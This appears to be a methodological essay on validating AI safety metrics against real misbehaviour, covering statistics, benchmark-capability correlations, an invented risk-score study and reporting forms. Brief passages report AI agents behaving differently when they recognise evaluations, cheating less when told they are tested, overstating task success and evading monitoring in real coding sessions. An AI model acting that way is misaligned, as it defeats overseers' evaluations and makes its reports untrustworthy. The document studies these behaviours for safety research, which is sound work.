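*Preregistration* means filing the hypotheses, the metric, the exclusions and the statistical test with a public registry before seeing the results. A team can still change its plan, but readers can see what changed. Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour and published the p-values for every version. They compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. One assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. The other extrapolated from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test built from real prompts that had provoked bad answers.

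| Version of the forecasts | p-value against previous rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, improved method, outcomes still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, errors corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

One corrected error was a previous rate copied as 74 cases per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7, which had made the simpler forecast look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues say that nobody should treat the final 0.047 as confirmatory. Without the registered versions, readers would have seen only a significant result. *Safety, or Just Capability?* also had hypotheses written down in advance, but it calls all its analyses exploratory because the hypotheses had no independent timestamps and later stages were planned after earlier results were seen.

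A team that has already searched can test the whole search by permutation:

1. Shuffle the criterion values among the models.
2. Rerun the entire search on the shuffled data, with every layer, prompt, threshold and exclusion.
3. Record the best correlation.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count how often the best shuffled correlation matches or beats the real one.

If that happens 1,800 times, the p-value is 0.18, even if the winning version had a p-value of 0.01 on its own. The test works only if the team includes every version it tried, and if some models are related, the shuffle must account for model families. The test doesn't reduce the inflation in the winning correlation.

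*Nested held-out testing* estimates how well the search would do on a new model. With eight models, the team sets one aside, runs the whole search on the other seven, fits a line to the winner and predicts the eighth model's misbehaviour rate. It repeats this for each of the eight models. A common mistake is to choose the layer using all eight models and hold one out only when fitting the line. The held-out model has then already influenced the choice of layer.

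The team should judge these predictions by whether their errors are smaller than those from predicting the average outcome of the other seven models. The predictions' correlation with the outcomes can mislead. If the metric is useless and the line predicts that average, the correlation is exactly −1, because leaving out a model with a high outcome lowers the average of the rest.

### What a simpler score already predicts

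The simplest predictor gives the same answer every time, and some published scores are no better. R-Judge's headline score is F1, and 52.7% of its records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690. Five of the 21 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

For a new safety metric, the obvious rival is general capability. *Incremental validity* is what a metric predicts beyond what simpler, already available measures predict, and one way to measure it is the *partial correlation*. An analyst fits a line that predicts the metric from capability and another that predicts the criterion from capability, then correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. With m for the metric, c for the criterion and g for general capability, the formula is

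partial correlation = (r_mc − r_mg × r_cg) / √((1 − r_mg²)(1 − r_cg²))

Suppose the metric and the criterion correlate at 0.70, and each correlates at 0.80 with capability. The partial correlation between the metric and the criterion, controlling for capability, is (0.70 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.17. Capability alone explains 64% of the variance in the criterion, and adding the metric raises that to 65%. A paper could therefore truthfully report a correlation of 0.70 for a metric that makes forecasts only about 1% more accurate than capability alone does.

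With 24 independent models, the 95% interval around the partial correlation of 0.17 runs from −0.26 to 0.54. Errors in the capability score can also distort the partial correlation, because adjusting for an imperfect score removes only part of capability's influence. If the score had a reliability of 0.91, a metric that added nothing beyond capability would still have a partial correlation of 0.17 in this example.

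### Safetywashing and its successors

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far existing safety benchmarks were measuring capability. The title refers to passing off capability gains as safety progress. Their main analysis covered 26 chat models, and a separate one covered 27 base models (models without chat training). They used principal component analysis to combine 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, where higher scores meant safer models.

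| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
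| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics tended to follow capability, while scores on tests of how it behaves did not, but the researchers warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. They recommended reporting this correlation for every new safety benchmark.

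The scoring formula alone can determine how strongly a metric correlates with accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. Part of the Brier score improves automatically when a model gets more answers right, and a version without that part had a correlation of only 0.20.

The study's correlations depend on the range of models sampled, and the small sample makes them imprecise. The chat models varied widely in ability, from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. If they had varied half as much in capability, the range formula would lower TruthfulQA's correlation from 0.81 to about 0.57. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.40 as low, but with 26 independent models, the interval around 0.40 runs from about 0 to 0.69. The top of that interval is above 0.675, the average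 correlation between the capability tests themselves.

Ren and colleagues did not measure any outcome that the safety benchmarks were supposed to predict. A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability could still improve a forecast of harm. They acknowledge that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since it could be unrelated to everything else as well.

Later studies report different correlations between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and how highly people rate a model's answers. Petrova and Burden's alignment factor correlated at 0.72 with capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, capability correlated at 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks across 21 models, and at 0.34 across an expanded set of 41. These studies used different criteria and models, so their results do not refute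 one another, but a capability correlation from one set of models is a poor predictor of the correlation in another.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* also tested safety scores against outside outcomes with capability held constant, which the 2024 study did not do. None of three safety benchmarks predicted success at customer-service tasks, but with about 20 models the study could reliably detect only partial correlations of 0.62 or more. AgentHarm did predict resistance to jailbreaks, with a partial correlation of 0.72, and resampling developers gave an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score compliance with harmful requests, so this result is good evidence that they measure the same thing but weak evidence about safety in general.

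### When capability is part of the mechanism

Adjusting a metric's score for capability can remove the hazard it is meant to measure. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. More capable models usually have more of this knowledge, and an attacker benefits from it whether or not it comes from general capability. The unadjusted score is therefore more useful to a company that wants to know how dangerous a model is. The adjusted score measures whether the model knows more than others of similar ability.

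A partial correlation near zero still shows that the metric added little to a forecast from capability in the models tested. This makes the metric redundant for those models but not invalid, and it may not be redundant for later ones. If a developer learned to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without making it less capable in other ways, a forecast based on capability would be badly wrong for that model, while WMDP could detect the removal. A validation sample without such models could not have shown this advantage.

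The same reasoning applies to hazards that shrink as models improve, such as accidents caused by misunderstanding instructions. A metric that predicts these accidents is no less accurate when capability also predicts them. Ren and colleagues reasonably argue that safety researchers should spend less effort on problems that larger models will solve anyway, but their argument concerns research priorities rather than a metric's accuracy.

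### Predicting models outside the sample

A developer's practices can change the relation between a metric and its criterion, so a validation should include forecasts for developers whose models were not used to fit the prediction line. The team leaves out every model from one developer, fits the line to the rest and predicts the criterion for the omitted models. Suppose those models misbehave in 3 more conversations per 100 than other developers' models with the same risk score. The metric may still rank them perfectly, but the forecasts will be too low by 3 conversations per 100. A release threshold based on those forecasts would let through models whose actual rate of misbehavior is above the limit.

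Such shifts seem to be common. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that, after adjusting for capability, the developer's identity accounted for about 34% of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaking, and 57% on resisting jailbreaks. The average result of a developer's earlier models is therefore a strong baseline to compare with any metric when predicting how that developer's new model will behave.

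The strictest test is to fix the rule in advance and use it to predict results for models released later. The team records beforehand the exact prompts, the judge version, the slope and intercept of the prediction line, and any cut-off. Randomly splitting existing models is a weaker test because newer models can then help predict results for older ones.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used this kind of time order to predict benchmark scores, learning only from models that existed before each target's release and a few of the target's own scores. For eight models from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-4.1, the median error was 6 to 12 points with one known score, 3 to 8 with five, and 4 or less with ten, though the largest errors could be much higher than the median. These forecasts are useful for predicting other benchmark results, but they give little evidence of how a model behaves in use.

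A prediction about later models should be scored on those models alone. Partway through adding models, *Safety, or Just Capability?* predicted that the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaking would end up between −0.20 and 0.25 across all models, old and new. The final correlation was −0.16, but the data already included 27 of the 40 models at the time of the prediction. Among the 13 new models, the correlation was 0.01, with an interval from about −0.54 to 0.56, which is too wide to provide much evidence for or against the prediction.

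Some criteria are also harder to forecast than others. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On one science test, the probability a model gave the right answer correlated closely with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share fell to 40% when they measured that probability relative to the listed wrong answers, and fell further when they scored answers as simply right or wrong. The probabilities of the wrong answers also change, and those changes are harder to predict. Misbehaviour that depends on which of several actions a model prefers may be hard to forecast for the same reason.

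### Evaluation against deployment

Williams and colleagues' forecasts are among the few that researchers have checked against real use. As noted earlier, their correlation of 0.91 with actual rates mainly reflects the difference between common and rare misbehaviour, and the previous model's rates capture much of that difference too. The paper lists 27 forecasts for disallowed content such as harassment and extremism. On a logarithmic scale, these simulated forecasts correlate at 0.89 with the actual rates, and the previous model's rates correlate at 0.83. The simulated forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.6, and the previous model's rates by 1.8. Without one case, in which extremism rose from about 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 turns, the two are equally accurate.

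However, reusing old rates can never predict a change, and simulation should help with that. Among categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. But this comparison selects categories by how much their rates changed, which nobody knows before release. Across all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Simulation alone was right in six cases and Challenging Prompts alone in two, a difference that chance could easily produce. In three of those six, Challenging Prompts had found no unsafe answers from either model and so made no prediction. Simulation is probably the better method, but the evidence is weaker than the success rates of 92% and 54% in the 13 selected cases suggest.

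Reports should also give errors in the criterion's own units, because ratios can hide their practical size. For GPT-5.4, the forecast for harassment was 36.5 cases per 100,000 turns and the actual rate was 63.4. For extremism, the forecast was 1.3 and the actual rate was 4.6. The ratio of actual to forecast cases was larger for extremism (3.5 against 1.7), but over a million turns the forecast was too low by 269 cases for harassment and 33 for extremism. A company planning how many reviewers to hire needs the counts, while one worried about a rare and severe harm may care more about the ratio.

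The criterion can also change over time. For the typical category, rates varied more while one model was in use than they changed from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues fixed their measurement window in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release, so they could not choose the weeks that best fitted the forecasts.

Staged safety tests can also be too pessimistic. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the evaluation was testing, so subtracting a constant would not correct the scores, and the evaluation may rank a safer model below a more dangerous one. Models that recognise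 a test may behave differently outside it. Hsu and Arnesen saw no significant change when they told agents they were being evaluated, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that a similar message cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating on one task from 34% of runs to 7%.

The software around a model also affects how it behaves. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) tested three models in four set-ups, scoring how well each helped users to check its answers. Instructions that raised one model to the top score made no difference to another. The experiment is small, with 180 transcripts, or 15 for each combination of model and set-up, but one clear case is enough to show that a model's score in one set-up need not carry over to another. When a company deploys the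 same model in several products, this kind of validation should treat each combination of model and set-up as a separate unit.

Researchers outside the labs can now measure some criteria in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of overstated success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. That is enough to estimate an overall rate, but comparing models takes much more data. A study would need about 3,800 sessions from each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between overstatement rates of 2% and 3%.

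## How to report a claim of predictive power: a worked example

In this invented study, a team has built a risk score and wants to show that it predicts misbehaviour. The team tests nine ordinary models from five developers and three model organisms, which it made by training copies of one open model to misbehave, each in a different way. Human readers check 1,000 conversations per model, and the criterion is the percentage in which they find misbehaviour. The last column gives the forecasts from a line fitted to all 12 models.

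| Model | Kind | Risk score | Misbehaviour (%) | Forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 1 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 2 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 3 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 4 | Ordinary | 4 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | Ordinary | 5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | Ordinary | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 7 | Ordinary | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | Ordinary | 4 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 9 | Ordinary | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | Built to misbehave | 9 | 20 | 16.6 |
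| 11 | Built to misbehave | 10 | 22 | 18.6 |
| 12 | Built to misbehave | 11 | 18 | 20.6 |

On a scatter plot, the ordinary models form a loose clump in the bottom left corner, with no visible slope. The three organisms are far from them, at the top right. No model scores between 5 and 9 or misbehaves at a rate between 6% and 18%, so the fitted line crosses a wide gap with no data.

### Where the 0.92 comes from

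The table shows the three sums used to calculate each Pearson correlation: the squared deviations of the scores from their mean, the squared deviations of the rates from their mean, and the products of each model's two deviations.

| | Average score | Average rate | Score squares | Rate squares | Products | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine ordinary models | 3 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
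| Three organisms | 10 | 20 | 2 | 8 | −2 | −0.50 |
| Gap between the groups | | | 110.25 | 576 | 252 | |
| All 12 models | 4.75 | 8 | 124.25 | 594 | 251 | 0.92 |

For the ordinary models, the correlation is 1/√(12 × 10), or 0.09. For all 12 models, it is 251/√(124.25 × 594), or 0.92. Each sum in the bottom row is the total of the three rows above. The gap between the groups adds 252 to the sum of the products, and the differences within the groups subtract 1, so the entire positive correlation comes from the gap.

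On Fisher's scale, the standard error is 1/√9, or 0.33, for all 12 models and 1/√6, or 0.41, for the nine ordinary ones. The 95% interval for the correlation is 0.75 to 0.98 for all 12 and −0.61 to 0.71 for the nine. Three organisms are too few to calculate an interval, because the formula would divide by zero.

The interval from 0.75 to 0.98 is naive because it is calculated as if the 12 models were random draws from a single population. Other teams that used the same mix of models would probably find high correlations too, but those correlations would not help anyone choose between two ordinary models. Using ranks reduces the problem but does not remove it. Spearman's correlation is 0.64 for all 12 models and 0.15 for the ordinary ones.

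The score separates the two groups. If it were unrelated to how the team made the models, the three organisms would take the top three places by chance once in 220 times. But this probability is correct only if the organisms are independent, and they share a base model. If they count as one data point, its chance of ranking first out of ten is 1 in 10.

The data neither show nor rule out predictive power among ordinary models. The interval includes a true correlation of 0.7, which would make the score very useful, and one of −0.6, which would make it misleading. A test on nine models would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time. A critic who cited the 0.09 as proof that the score fails would also be overclaiming.

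### A release rule based on the wrong line

Suppose a company will release a model only if it misbehaves in no more than 5% of conversations, and forecasts that rate from the line fitted to all 12 models. Among the ordinary models, this rule blocks models 4, 5 and 8, whose actual rates are 5%, 4% and 3%. It passes model 2, which has a forecast of 2.4% but is the only ordinary model whose actual rate is over the limit.

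The line misses the ordinary models' rates by 2.1 percentage points on average, even though the team used those models to fit it. Guessing 4% for every ordinary model would miss by 0.9 points on average. A fairer test of the score is to hold out one ordinary model at a time, as in the previous section. A line fitted to the other eight misses the held-out model's rate by 1.1 points on average, and the mean of the eight misses it by 1.0. In this sample, the score does not improve forecasts for ordinary models.

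The team doesn't need Thorndike's correction to adjust the 0.92, because it can calculate the correlation among ordinary models directly. The scores have a standard deviation of 3.36 across all 12 models and 1.22 across the ordinary ones, so u is 2.74 and the corrected correlation would be 0.66. But the correction is valid only if the models follow one line with even scatter throughout, and these don't. The typical scatter around the line through all 12 models is 2.9 points, while the ordinary models' rates have a standard deviation of only 1.1.

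A reader can catch this mistake only if the paper shows how it reached the 0.66. The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (AERA, APA and NCME) states that anyone who adjusts a correlation for range restriction or measurement error should report the adjusted and unadjusted figures, the procedure, and every statistic used in it. The same chapter warns that samples chosen for extreme scores usually can't give adequate information about how a test relates to its criterion. It also recommends regression equations over correlations for linking a particular score to a particular level of performance, as the company's release rule does.

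### Two versions of the abstract

An overclaiming paper would put it like this:

> Our risk score strongly predicts misbehaviour across 12 language models (r = 0.92, p < 0.001).

Both numbers are correct. The trouble is with "predicts" and "across 12 language models", which invite readers to apply the result to whichever models they care about. The data allow this instead:

> Our risk score was higher for all three models we trained to misbehave than for any of the nine ordinary models. Among the ordinary models, its correlation with misbehaviour was 0.09 (95% interval −0.61 to 0.71), so we cannot say whether it predicts which of them misbehave more.

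The second version is longer and less exciting, so a team competing for attention has reason to prefer the first. Under the testing standards, if nobody has evaluated a common or likely interpretation of a score, the developer should say so and strongly caution users against that interpretation. Ranking ordinary models is the most likely use of a risk score, so the caution belongs in the abstract, where people will see it.

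### What medical researchers have to report

Medical journals have had a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests since 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is the current version and has 30 items, several of which would have exposed the problem in the invented study. Researchers must state the test's intended use and whether they recruited patients consecutively, at random or for convenience. They must also report how severe the disease was among the sick and what other conditions the rest had. For the invented study, the equivalent entry would be "organisms 18–22%, ordinary models 3–6%, nothing in between."

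Another item is whether the people who assessed the outcome knew the test results. In the invented study, readers who knew that a transcript came from an organism might find misbehaviour more readily, which would widen the gap between the groups. The team should hide the model's identity and risk score from the readers.

A checklist does not guarantee good reporting. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported an average of only 1.4 more items after the 2003 version of the STARD checklist. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care and found that they reported 19.7 of the 30 items on average. Only five mentioned following STARD in their methods. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension for medical AI, adds items such as where the data came from. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial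 Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to use, so a form for machine-learning metrics should be short.

### Cards for metrics

Machine-learning researchers have proposed several reporting forms of their own, usually called cards. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes the one closest to what a validation needs, a card for metrics that score explanations of a model's decisions. It covers the metric's assumptions, validation evidence and known failures. It also covers how a method could score well without improving the property the metric is meant to measure, which few researchers report unless required to.

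The field for validation evidence is too loose, though. It covers sensitivity and stability analyses and correlations with related metrics, but not an outside criterion or the sample behind a correlation. The invented team could satisfy it by entering "r = 0.92". In Gipiškis and Kurasova's worked example, the entry describes how a technical setting affects one metric and gives no figures.

Other proposals supply missing items. *Measurement Without Validity* recommends making agreement between raters a required field. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed for it, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. The template in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis, has a field for what an evaluation should not be used for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state which people,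 tasks and AI systems its findings cover, and what evidence would justify extending them. That advice is for trials with human participants, but it applies equally well to metrics.

There is little evidence yet that such cards help readers. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a general template, acknowledges that its usefulness is not yet established and calls for studies of how well readers understand the template and how much effort it takes to fill in. The evidence that reporting needs to improve is stronger. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, audited roughly 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, and that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. When several organisations had reported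 the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. A validation study that takes its metric scores from published tables inherits these discrepancies.

### A short reporting form

The form below has 11 rows, filled in for the invented study. Some entries add details that its abstract would leave out.

| Item | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|
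| Intended decision | Choose models for closer review. Not for ranking ordinary models or setting release limits. |
| Target population | Ordinary models that companies are considering for release. The three organisms are outside it. |
| How the team chose units | Nine models it could access, chosen for convenience; three organisms, trained to misbehave. |
| Independent units | Nine ordinary models from five developers; three organisms from one base model. |
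| Criterion | Share of 1,000 conversations with misbehaviour, judged by people who did not know the model or its score. Reliability among ordinary models about 0.7. |
| Full scatter | All 12 pairs of values, labelled by group and developer. |
| Results within groups | Ordinary 0.09; organisms −0.50, from three points. |
| Intervals | Ordinary −0.61 to 0.71, or −0.86 to 0.90 if the nine models amount to five. |
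| Searches made | Three versions of the score tried, no models dropped. Results for all three in an appendix. |
| Baselines | Average of the other ordinary models: misses by 1.0 point. General capability: not tested. |
| Prediction error | Held-out ordinary models: misses by 1.1 points. |

The reliability of 0.7 comes from the number of conversations. With 1,000 per model, a rate of 4% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. The corresponding error variance is about 0.38, roughly 30% of the variance in the ordinary models' rates. This noise could therefore hide part of a real correlation, but a perfect metric would still have an expected correlation of about 0.83 with the measured rates.

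If a journal had room for only one row, that row should be the full scatter. With 12 labelled pairs of numbers, a reader can recalculate the correlations, intervals and prediction errors, and a later team can add its own models. But readers can't tell from a scatter plot that the team tried three versions of the score, or which decision it had in mind.

Most of the form takes little work to fill in, since the team already has the data. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest letting a language model draft the factual fields of their card and leaving the fields that need judgement to the researchers. That would work here too. The baselines take much more work if nobody has measured capability, as does the criterion if people have to read thousands of conversations.

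### What system cards disclose

System cards are the safety reports that companies publish with new models. Their headline claims about alignment are often comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

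With that many tasks, a comparison of two models can be very precise, but it can't show whether the test predicts an outcome across models, because a correlation between two points is always 1 or −1 unless there is a tie. Support for the prediction has to come from other evidence, such as the forecasts that Williams and colleagues checked against real use.

The Astra card contains some of what the form requires. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them written by an attacker model that it had kept out of training. It warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test sets do not represent average traffic. Six days after publication, it added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. More companies should state the limits on what readers may conclude this plainly.

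OpenAI also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and data sets change, so an outsider can't assemble a validation sample by taking one score from each card. Outsiders also often lack the best evidence on the criterion, real behaviour, because, as OpenAI notes elsewhere, labs usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers. Labs could avoid both problems by rerunning a fixed test on all their available models and publishing each score beside a misbehaviour rate from real use, without releasing any conversations.

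*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects to basing broad claims about alignment on tests of mundane use. In the form's terms, the target population is wrong, because fewer flags on routine coding tasks are good evidence about routine coding but weak evidence about rare, high-stakes situations. The objection would be too strong against a company that limited its claim to routine work.

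Readers can judge small samples more easily when companies print the counts. In categories where misbehaviour rates had changed substantially, Williams and colleagues report that their simulation was closer to the truth than the previous model's rates in "73% (8/11)" of cases, and closer than Challenging Prompts in "100% (4/4)". The counts let a reader calculate 95% intervals of about 39% to 94% for the first result and about 40% to 100% for the second, which would have looked far more secure than the first if only the percentages had been given.

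### When only eight models exist

A developer could fairly object that nobody can collect the evidence the form requires. Few frontier models exist at any one time, so even the minimum of ten that Perlitz and colleagues recommend may not be available. With eight independent models, an observed correlation of 0.50 has an interval from −0.32 to 0.89. The observed correlation would have to be about 0.89 for the lower end of its interval to reach 0.50.

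Adding old models or organisms would narrow the interval, but the correlation would then describe a different population. A team with eight models would do better to keep the eight and limit its claim to them. If the team is choosing which model to use for a job now, and these are the only candidates, they are the whole target population, so the result has measurement error but no sampling error. The team could truthfully write that its score put 24 of the 28 pairs in the same order as their measured misbehaviour rates, but that claim would not cover any later model.

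The team could also make a claim about transcripts. Suppose that, in each of the eight models, conversations with high risk scores contain more misbehaviour than those with low scores. If the score were useless, all eight models would show this pattern only once in 256 times. The result is compatible with the pattern holding in anywhere from 63% to 100% of similar models, so it is decent evidence that the score can help reviewers decide what to read. It does not show that a model with a higher average score is more dangerous.

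To claim that the score predicts misbehaviour in future models, the team has to test it on models released later. It can publish a fixed forecasting rule now and compare it with a baseline at each release. A rule no better than the baseline would have only a 1 in 32 chance of coming closer on all of the next five independent models. Until it has those results, the team could write, "Across the eight frontier models available in June, the score correlated at 0.80 with misbehaviour (95% interval 0.22 to 0.96); we have not tested it on later models."

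How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. AERA, APA and NCME accept that testers may have to rely on less data when data are expensive, and that higher stakes may require stronger evidence. With frontier models, the stakes are high and there are very few data points. It is reasonable to use a score validated on eight models to decide which model's transcripts to read first, because a mistake wastes only some reading time. But a company that releases a model solely because it scored low is relying on a correlation that could be as weak as 0.22.
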